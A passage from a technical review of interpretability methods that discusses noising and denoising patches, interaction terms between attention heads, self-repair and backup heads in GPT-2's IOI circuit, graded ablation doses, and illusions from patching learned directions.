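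Another option is to choose prompts that differ less. With symmetric token replacement, the narrow kind of swap that Zhang and Nanda recommend, the interaction on IOI nearly disappears and the two rankings almost match. But all four Induction Heads then drop out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names. These heads contribute almost entirely through the interaction, so prompts that remove it also remove the evidence for them. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore a poor sign that the prompts are the right ones.

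Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used for their knockouts, doesn't allow a comparison between removing and restoring a component. No prompt produces the average activation, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the component, and the denoising effect and INT are undefined.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information. A head with a large denoising effect and a negative INT probably has substitutes on the clean prompt, while a head with no denoising effect and a positive INT can contribute only when other parts of the network are working. They checked these readings against the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the IOI heads, and the sign of INT was largely consistent within each group. Few other circuits have such clearly separated roles. Where many components share several functions, INT would mix their contributions and be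 hard to interpret.

Even on IOI, the sign of INT doesn't determine a head's role. Heads 10.7 and 5.5 both have a positive INT, but 10.7 pushes the model towards the wrong name. INT also compares a head with the rest of the network as a whole, so it can't identify which components the head interacts with. Three of four backup heads have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, even though all four behave like Name Movers and have a negative INT, which suggests that they stand in for the Name Movers.

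### Removing two parts at once

To find out which parts interact, an experimenter has to remove them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction, xINT, as whatever the separate effects fail to account for:

effect of removing A and B = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + xINT(A, B)

In the AND network, removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR network, removing either one alone has no effect and removing both lowers the output by 1, so xINT is +1. A negative xINT means that removing A has a smaller effect once B is gone, and a positive xINT means that it has a larger effect. These signs are the reverse of INT's, which was +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Both conventions appear in the same paper, and a reader who assumes that "positive" means the same thing in each will confuse dependence with redundancy.

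#### The circuit and everything else

Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing the other 118 heads as well lowers it by only 3.68 in total. Removing all 144 heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the result.

Removing the 118 other heads while the circuit is intact costs 1.44. The cross-interaction is −2.52, and the sum comes out as it should, apart from rounding:

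4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

The other heads increase the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working. Once the circuit has been removed, removing the other heads as well raises the logit difference by 2.52 − 1.44 = 1.08. This is because, when only the circuit is removed, the other heads process the clean prompt without the circuit's signals and push the model towards "John". That push disappears when every head carries values from the corrupted prompt.

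This complicates the knockout test. Removing the circuit does 129% as much damage as removing all heads (4.75 versus 3.68), so the damage from removing all heads is not an upper limit against which to measure the circuit's share. Nearly a quarter of the 4.75 comes from what the remaining heads do in the circuit's absence, so a large knockout effect is partly due to those heads. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar result for IOI in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where they removed connections instead of heads.

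The 1.44 is also the shortfall in an isolation test, where only the circuit keeps its clean values. Wang and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.46, but they used mean ablation, which disrupts the model less than the resampling used here.

#### Pairs of heads and MLP blocks

Measuring smaller groups identifies the interactions behind such totals. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head have a negative cross-interaction. The strongest, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5. This fits the published circuit, in which the S-Inhibition Heads rely on the other heads for information about the repeated name. Once one head in a pair is removed, removing the other does less damage.

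All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover Head have a positive cross-interaction (xINT), but the heads in each pair aren't redundant. For example, removing Negative Name Mover Head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after S-Inhibition Head 8.6 is removed. Measured as a drop in the logit difference, the effect of removing 10.7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62, an increase of about 0.63, even though the head now matters less. Head 10.7's harm depends on 8.6 much as a helpful head's contribution might, and the interaction is positive only because 10.7's contribution is harmful. Classifying every positive xINT as an OR would therefore misclassify all eight pairs.

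In the greater-than circuit, which predicts a later year, the same analysis found a positive cross-interaction between MLP 2 and both MLP 1 and MLP 3. The published description of the circuit presents the early MLP blocks mostly as a chain, each relying on those before it, but in a pure chain every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. Removing MLP 1 alone lowers the score for later years by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two blocks overlap in function and scoring them one at a time understates their contribution. The signs were the same under mean ablation and resampling, which makes it less likely that they depend on the replacement value.

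In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues found a much larger excess in the IOI circuit. Removing the three Name Movers together lowered the logit difference by just 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They define interaction as the joint effect minus that sum, so for pairs it has the same sign as xINT.

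For sets of more than two components, the full sum needs a term for every pair, every triple and every larger subset. The circuit's 26 heads would need about 67 million such terms. Researchers can sometimes avoid computing them separately. Gong and colleagues prove that when a fixed set is removed, the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all the interactions that link the component to that set. Finding this change takes two measurements of the effect, but it doesn't show how the total divides among the set's members.

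#### Checking the gates by removing two edges

Chen and colleagues labelled edges as AND, OR or ADDER by searching in both directions. They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. The results were as expected from the labels. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge changed little. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

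The labels also matched the heads' published roles fairly well. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function.

Circuits from the combined search did more damage when removed than circuits of the same size found by noising alone, presumably because they included more of the parallel branches. But they reproduced the model's behaviour in isolation no better, so a researcher who ran only the isolation test would see no reason to search in both directions. The three gate labels still don't properly fit the Negative Name Movers, because these are harmful heads that depend on another head.

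### What patching one head at a time leaves open

Researchers who have measured an attention head's effect tend to reuse that measurement when they describe the rest of a circuit. This assumes that the effect would stay the same if another head changed. Kadu and colleagues show that experiments on one head at a time, which they call single-site patching, generally can't test that assumption.

Consider a head A that feeds a head B, and describe each head's output by a single number, a and b. Both are 0 on the clean prompt. When the experimenter changes A, B recomputes its own output and ends up at b = a. Here are two possible mechanisms for the model's output:

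Mechanism 1: Y = a + b

Mechanism 2: Y = a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Single-site patching provides only the first three rows, and both mechanisms give the same outputs in them. The outputs would match for patches of any size, because the extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a. But with A at 1, moving B from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output under the first mechanism and 2 under the second. This difference appears only in the last row, which requires controlling both heads at once.

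Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much single-site patching leaves undetermined. If the output could be any cubic polynomial in a and b, it would have ten coefficients. Patching one head at a time produces only states that lie on two straight lines. Along each line the output is a cubic in one variable, with four coefficients, and the lines cross at the clean state, so the data determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the ten coefficients and leave three (30.0%) undetermined. With five heads, the data determine 16 of 56 coefficients and leave 71.4% undetermined. Patching the heads jointly, using every combination of four values per head, would determine all the coefficients.

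These percentages hold only if B responds linearly to A. If A's signal passes through a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or more can stay hidden. If it passes through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial term can stay hidden. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching always gave some evidence of every cubic term, but the evidence was often weak. Kadu and colleagues worked out from each connection which interaction would be hardest to detect. In 171 runs, the mean square of that interaction was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching. The runs shared prompts and tasks, and they designed the analysis after inspecting the data, so the count describes only these runs, not transformers in general.

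The comparison between single-site and joint patching also depended on how far each patch moved an activation. The single-site patches moved it up to 1.5 times the distance between its clean and replacement values. When the joint patches went no further than the replacement value, joint patching appeared to test some interaction less well than single-site patching in 105 of the 185 runs. Giving the joint patches the same range as the single-site patches reduced that number to 9.

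### Testing whether an effect carries over

The missing rows can be filled by running them. Let u be a replacement output for A and v one for B. Kadu and colleagues compute

contrast = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean)] − [Y(clean, v) − Y(clean, clean)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect in an otherwise clean run. The contrast is 0 if B's effect is the same in both cases, as in the first mechanism above, and it is 1 for the second mechanism. Single-site patching gives only the second bracket, so the test needs two more runs of the model for each pair of replacement values.

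They applied it to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition Head as A and a Name Mover Head as B. They tested all 12 pairings of four S-Inhibition Heads with three Name Movers on three prompts. After they discarded runs whose output barely varied, 31 remained, each with 256 combinations of replacement values. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over the 256 combinations. The largest deviation for a single combination in a run was typically 17.4%.

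Estimating the missing rows from single-site data did not work. A cubic model fitted to those data missed the contrast by 7.45 logits in the median run, whereas guessing zero missed it by 0.010.

#### Small here, large elsewhere

The measurements differ in what the experimenter lets the network recompute, which is why a change of 2.62% looks inconsistent with an interaction of −2.281 at head 9.9, or +1.236 at head 8.6.

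An S-Inhibition Head changes where a Name Mover attends, and therefore what the Name Mover writes. Kadu and colleagues set the Name Mover's output to a chosen value, which blocks this effect. Suppose the Name Mover computes b = s × n, where s is the signal from the S-Inhibition Head and n is the information about the names, and the model's output is b. Let s and n both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The S-Inhibition Head is then one of two inputs to an AND gate, with an INT of +1. But if the experimenter sets b directly, s no longer affects the output and the contrast is 0, because the interaction takes place inside the Name Mover, before the point where the experimenter intervenes.

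INT also changes far more of the network than the contrast does. For head 9.9, INT compares a run in which the rest of the network processes the clean prompt with one in which it processes the corrupted prompt. The contrast changes one S-Inhibition Head and leaves the rest of the network on the clean prompt, with the other Name Movers and the backup heads still available.

The small contrast therefore supports the narrow claim that the model's output combines the two heads' fixed outputs almost by addition. It doesn't justify adding the effects of two ordinary patches, because an ordinary patch to an S-Inhibition Head lets the Name Mover recompute its output. Kadu and colleagues say this, and note that their result doesn't contradict the mechanism Wang and colleagues found.

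#### How firm the result is

Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because they chose the analysis after seeing the data. They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast was small by both of their criteria in all eight templates. The stricter criterion was 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, including the overshooting patches. In the original runs that range was about six and a half times the typical effect, so the limit corresponds to roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

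The plan also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in IOI. Their contrasts were so small that only 111 of 268 clearly exceeded the numerical noise of the computation, compared with 281 of 281 for the S-Inhibition Heads. The comparison remained unresolved, so under the registered rule the whole result stayed exploratory. Even a clear difference could have reflected the heads' depth rather than their role, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8.

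## Ablated components whose loss is offset by others

Ablating a component changes the input to every later component. Some of these may then contribute more to the right answer, or stop suppressing it. This effect, which researchers call self-repair, offsets part of the loss, so the ablated component looks less necessary than it was.

### The heads behind the Name Movers

The first known case came from the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found several heads for most of the circuit's functions and wanted to check that they had not missed any Name Movers. They knocked out all three known Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that affected the logits without going through another attention head, and called the eight strongest "Backup Name Mover Heads".

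In the intact model, four of these eight heads behave much like Name Movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

Wang and colleagues chose the backups by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the growth by removing each head twice, once with all three Name Movers working and once with them removed. Head 10.2 behaves as a backup should, with an effect on the logit difference that rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Heads 10.6 and 11.9 gain 0.10 and 0.07, and head 11.2 switches from harming the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 change by at most 0.02.

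The largest of these changes is in head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover Head rather than a backup. Its effect goes from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 after the knockout, a change of 1.52. This offsets part of the loss, because the head no longer works against "Mary".

### Compensation between whole layers

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that entire layers of a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family can compensate for the loss of others. They measured two effects for each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they resample-ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

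For most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it.

McGrath and colleagues compared the contribution of every later layer before and after an ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation also scaled fairly regularly with the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance, and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

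A toy model shows why the two changes are easy to confuse. One component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the final output is x + f. The experimenter sets x to 0.

| Later component | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, otherwise f = u | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

The ablation changes nothing in either row, but the later component compensates for the loss only in the self-repair row. In the erasure row, there was no output to replace.

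Wang and colleagues suspected that backup components come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can work without them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it might still contribute in GPT-2.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of prompts written for one task. They define the amount of repair as

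self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was incomplete on average. They find this somewhat reassuring for circuit searches, since a few components matter far more than the rest and would still stand out after losing a fraction of their measured effect. Components with borderline effects are more likely to be missed.

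#### Repair by rescaling

Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step named LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it larger. Ablating that head shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no components after it,

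change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, ablation removes a head's entire direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The self-repair is therefore 0.19, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

The result also depends on the replacement value. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping.

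Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They divided the LayerNorm repair on each token by the head's direct effect there, capped each result between 0% and 100%, and averaged the results. Without the caps, a few extreme percentages would dominate the average. The 30% figure could mean that LayerNorm offsets about a third of the effect on every token, or that it offsets the whole effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that something like the second case is possible and treat the number as a rough indication.

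LayerNorm's contribution is also measured as a share of the direct effect, although the paper's discussion section loosely calls it a share of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1, its total self-repair is 0.6 and LayerNorm supplies 0.3, then LayerNorm offsets 30% of the direct effect but provides half of the self-repair.

#### Neurons that oppose a head

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is 0.7 of self-repair by the definition above, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

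Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in the final MLP layers of several models. A few of them can offset a substantial part of the loss. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest repair effect, out of the layer's 11,008, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

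Self-repair varied just as erratically from token to token. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's entire direct effect on another, where ablating the head therefore improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

They speculated that some of it happens because several heads can do the same job, and whichever does it first may remove the cue for the others. They support this by reporting that the Backup Name Movers start moving names when given the input that normally goes to the Name Movers, and sometimes move names on ordinary text. However, induction heads and previous-token heads do not appear to have substitutes, which counts against the explanation.

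### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller applies an old example of this problem from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle's breaking is overdetermined, like the output of the OR network. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

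Someone who tests necessity by preventing one throw at a time will find that neither throw mattered in either version of the story. With preemption, a researcher who already knows the main component can ablate it and see what starts to matter, but overdetermination has no main component to ablate first.

Mueller expects an ordinary ablation to find the preempting component and miss only its backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged when the preempting component is ablated. Removing head 9.6, a Name Mover, from a clean run of the indirect object identification (IOI) task even raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers because they measured direct effects on the logits, which compensating changes in other heads do not mask.

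Exact redundancy may be uncommon in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel contributions usually add up, which leaves each with some measurable effect. But that effect can be small. If either of two neurons can bring a third close to its maximum, ablating one of them changes little, and a search that discards components with effects below a threshold will discard both. Mueller also warns that if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically miss those kinds.

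The suggested remedy extends the advice to run both noising and denoising. A search should keep a component if removing it harms the behaviour *or* if injecting its activation produces the behaviour.

### Ablations as doses on one scale

Most studies of self-repair compare a component at full strength with the same component ablated, which doesn't show what happens in between. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail.

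In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to chosen values and watched how 81 later directions responded. A direction here is a neuron or similar unit whose output always points the same way in the residual stream and varies only in size. They had picked the candidates from the weights alone, by checking whether their outputs raise or lower the model's scores for words such as "true", "false" and "lie".

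Let m be the midpoint between the core's activations on a prompt and on its partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the prompt's own. Replacing the core's activation with any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the activation is 3 on the prompt and 1 on its partner. Then m = 2 and Δ = −2, so λ(v) = v − 2. The clean value of 3 has a dose of +1, and the partner's value of 1 has a dose of −1. Zero ablation has a dose of −2, twice the partner's, so it removes the signal that the statement is true and also adds an exaggerated signal that it is false. Only the midpoint value of 2, which has a dose of 0, removes what distinguishes the two prompts.

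The same replacement can be a much larger dose on another pair:

| Replacement | Dose when the activations are 3 and 1 | Dose when they are 2.6 and 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean value) | +1 | +1 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean, here 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Zero | −2 | −12 |

Doses grow as the difference between the two prompts shrinks, because Δ is in the denominator. With real prompts, mean ablation gave a dose near 0 on average, but on some pairs the dose was as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resample ablation from the same task is about equally likely to give a dose near +1, which barely changes the core, or a dose near −1. The dose is near +1 when the donor prompt has the same verdict and near −1 when it has the opposite verdict.

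The IOI heads show the same spread. When Ahmad and colleagues mean-ablated Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9, the median dose was almost exactly 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of prompt pairs for 9.6 and 8% for 9.9.

### The linear law

To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues swapped its activation for the one on the partner prompt and recorded how far the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they describe it with a straight line:

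contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. The paper calls a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. Its contribution is therefore −0.79 in the clean model, −0.39 with the core neutral, and about 0 with the core fully swapped. The neuron opposes the verdict in the clean model and opposes it less when the core is neutral. A researcher who neutralised the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might mistake this for compensation.

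Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This count shows how many directions respond to the core, but not whether they respond linearly, because the test didn't take into account how well the line fitted.

To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of −1, 0 and +1, then measured the contributions at −½ and +½. The lines missed the new values by a median of 9% of each direction's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should do reasonably well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the precision-weighted squared error to about a quarter of the straight line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the test shows that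 the response is smooth and roughly linear, but it can't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves.

Past λ = −1 the response flattens, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their lines. A zero ablation can still have a λ of −2 or −12, but the line doesn't reliably predict its effect.

#### The law on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also treated heads 9.6 and 9.9 as a core, using 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these had a nearly linear response with a reliable negative slope. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. Head 11.10 had a curved response that became almost linear when the experimenters also fixed head 10.7, apparently because 11.10 receives much of the core's signal through 10.7.

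The number seven depends on the procedure. When Ahmad and colleagues took the reference values the same way as in the true-or-false task, all ten heads had a reliable slope.

Their slopes can be compared with the changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured after knocking out the Name Movers:

| Head | Group | Change in effect after the knockout | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
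| 11.2 | Backup Name Mover | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup Name Mover | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup Name Mover | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | Backup Name Mover | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.02 at most, in either direction | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup Name Mover | 0.02 at most, in either direction | −0.004 (not reliable) |

The columns are on different scales, and the interventions also differed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all three Name Movers with activations from prompts about unrelated people, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped two and left 10.0 working. Still, in both experiments 10.7 responded by far the most, followed by 11.2 and 10.2, and 10.1 barely responded.

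### Standing opposition or recruited backups

In the earlier account, a backup head takes over only when the main head fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing needs to be recruited, because the later components already respond to the core in the intact model and ablation only releases an opposition that was already there.

There is decent evidence for this account. A component that responded only to a failure should stay flat until the core's signal dropped below some level and then rise, and most directions don't show this pattern. The strength of the coupling is also partly visible in the weights, since directions whose input weights line up better with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The account also fits the MLP layers in Chinchilla and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found, all of which push against the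 answer before any ablation.

But a gradual response doesn't rule out a takeover, because a head that supplied whatever fraction of the signal was missing would also produce a straight line with a negative slope. The sign of the contribution in the intact model is more informative. The Mistral neuron's contribution starts at −0.79 and rises towards 0, so its opposition is weakening. Head 10.2's contribution starts at +0.05 and rises to +0.31, so it was already helping slightly and then helps more, which is close to what people meant by a backup.

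The word "counterweight" refers only to the slope, so it covers both cases. Another Mistral direction has own = +0.30 and γ = −0.08, so by its fitted line it supports the verdict in the clean model and supports it a little more once the core is neutral. In other words, the direction contributes more when the core contributes less. Ahmad and colleagues could reply that the core is holding back a contribution that would otherwise be larger. That may be right, but both descriptions fit the same numbers.

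They also concede that their results don't rule out a component that is uncoupled from the core in the intact model and switches on only under ablation. The attention layers that grew in Chinchilla might be such components, and the graded-dose experiments did not include them.

### Why the two LayerNorm shares differ

Rushing and Nanda attribute to LayerNorm repair worth about 30% of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues put LayerNorm's share at no more than 4.5%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

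Rushing and Nanda count the rescaling of the entire logit. In the worked example, a 2% change in scale added 0.20 because it applied to a logit of 10. Ahmad and colleagues measure how much rescaling changes one neuron's contribution. They obtain that contribution by comparing two runs with the core at the same dose, so rescaling of the rest of the stream affects both runs about equally and cancels. Only the rescaling of the neuron's own contribution remains, and it is small. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the observed rise in a neuron's contribution. That maximum came from a Qwen2.5-7B neuron with a clean contribution of −2.86. At a dose of −7, the change in scale multiplied contributions by 0.89, which accounts for 0.11 × 2.86 = 0.31 of the observed rise of 6.94. At a dose of −1, the share never exceeded 0.6%.

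The interventions also affect the size of the residual stream differently. Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm amplifies everything left in it. Swapping in the opposite signal doesn't necessarily shrink the stream, and a strong swap can make it grow. It grew in the Qwen case, so LayerNorm weakened the remaining contributions.

Ahmad and colleagues audited only three neurons, one in each of three models, with 50 prompt pairs per model. They state that the result does not carry over to deletion, the intervention Rushing and Nanda used, so both figures could easily be right.

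### What paired ablations and graded doses can correct

Ablating a second component after the first is the natural check for preemption, and it exposed head 10.2. It works when researchers already know which component to remove first. Otherwise they must search over sets of components, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, but such a search is infeasible in large models. Researchers also need to check what the second component contributed before the first ablation, because paired ablation alone can't distinguish a component that takes over from one whose opposition has weakened. Head 10.7, for example, would rank as the best backup in the circuit if judged only by how much its contribution grew.

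Graded doses fix a different problem, which is that an ordinary ablation is a different intervention on every prompt. An experimenter can set the component to the midpoint for each pair of prompts, instead of accepting whatever dose zero or mean ablation gives, and can see whether the response is gradual or sudden. Optimal ablation also chooses its replacement deliberately, but it uses a constant, so it can't match every pair's midpoint. Graded doses require matched prompts and a contrast with two sides. With more than two possible answers, the same replacement can be a different dose for each later component.

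Neither technique measures the effect a component would have without self-repair. At a dose of 0, the components that offset its loss still respond, so the drop in the output understates the direct effect. An experimenter can measure the direct effect by holding every later component and the LayerNorm scale at their clean values, but this also removes the component's effects through those later components. The S-Inhibition Heads, which help mainly by redirecting the Name Movers' attention, would then seem to do almost nothing.

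## Patching a learned direction instead of a whole activation

A single activation usually carries several kinds of information. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Patching a whole activation replaces all of this, so researchers looking for one piece of information often patch a single direction within the activation. They usually have to train a search procedure to find that direction, which adds a source of error. Patching a learned direction can change the answer by a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary prompts, and it can change it more than patching the whole activation does.

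### How to patch along one direction

An activation is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Let v be a direction in this space, written as a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation on v is a single number, p, which gives the point's position along v. To patch along v, the experimenter replaces p with its value on another prompt, the source prompt, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged:

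patched activation = activation + (p on source prompt − p) × v

If v points along one neuron, this is the same as patching that neuron. Any other v shifts several neurons together in fixed proportions.

Researchers rarely know v in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from pairs of prompts that differ in the information of interest. The experimenter starts with a random direction, patches along it, and measures how strongly the model favours the answer implied by the source prompt's information. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to strengthen this effect, while the model's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then tests the direction on new pairs, often by measuring interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the intended answer. Training rewards a direction only for changing the answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

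### A network with three hidden neurons

A very small example of the problem comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their network takes in a number x, computes three hidden neurons, and outputs x again:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Neuron h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries the signal.

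Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run on x = 5. One candidate direction, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The projection on v is 0.71 in the first run and 3.54 in the second. The patch adds the difference, 2.83, times v, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2.

| Patch | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
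| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The output changed because the patch set h₂ to 2, a value no input can produce. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determined how far the patch shifted the activation, and part of that shift went to h₂. Judged by the output alone, the mixed direction seems to carry the input as well as h₃ does, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. They also prove that, among mixes of a disconnected and a dormant direction, an equal mix shifts the dormant one the most.

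### The name's position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the IOI task, using DAS to find a direction for the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads. They worked at the last token in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, and trained one direction in the layer's MLP neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP layer in the task. The source prompt had the first two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model favour the repeated name.

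An MLP block is a convenient place to test for the illusion. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the output. Any direction in the MLP splits into a disconnected part, which the matrix turns into zero, and a readable part, which it passes on. The residual stream has no such split, so for the direction found there, "readable" means readable by the three Name Mover Heads.

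| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: readable part of it | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: disconnected part of it | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part of it | 127.5% | 63.1% |
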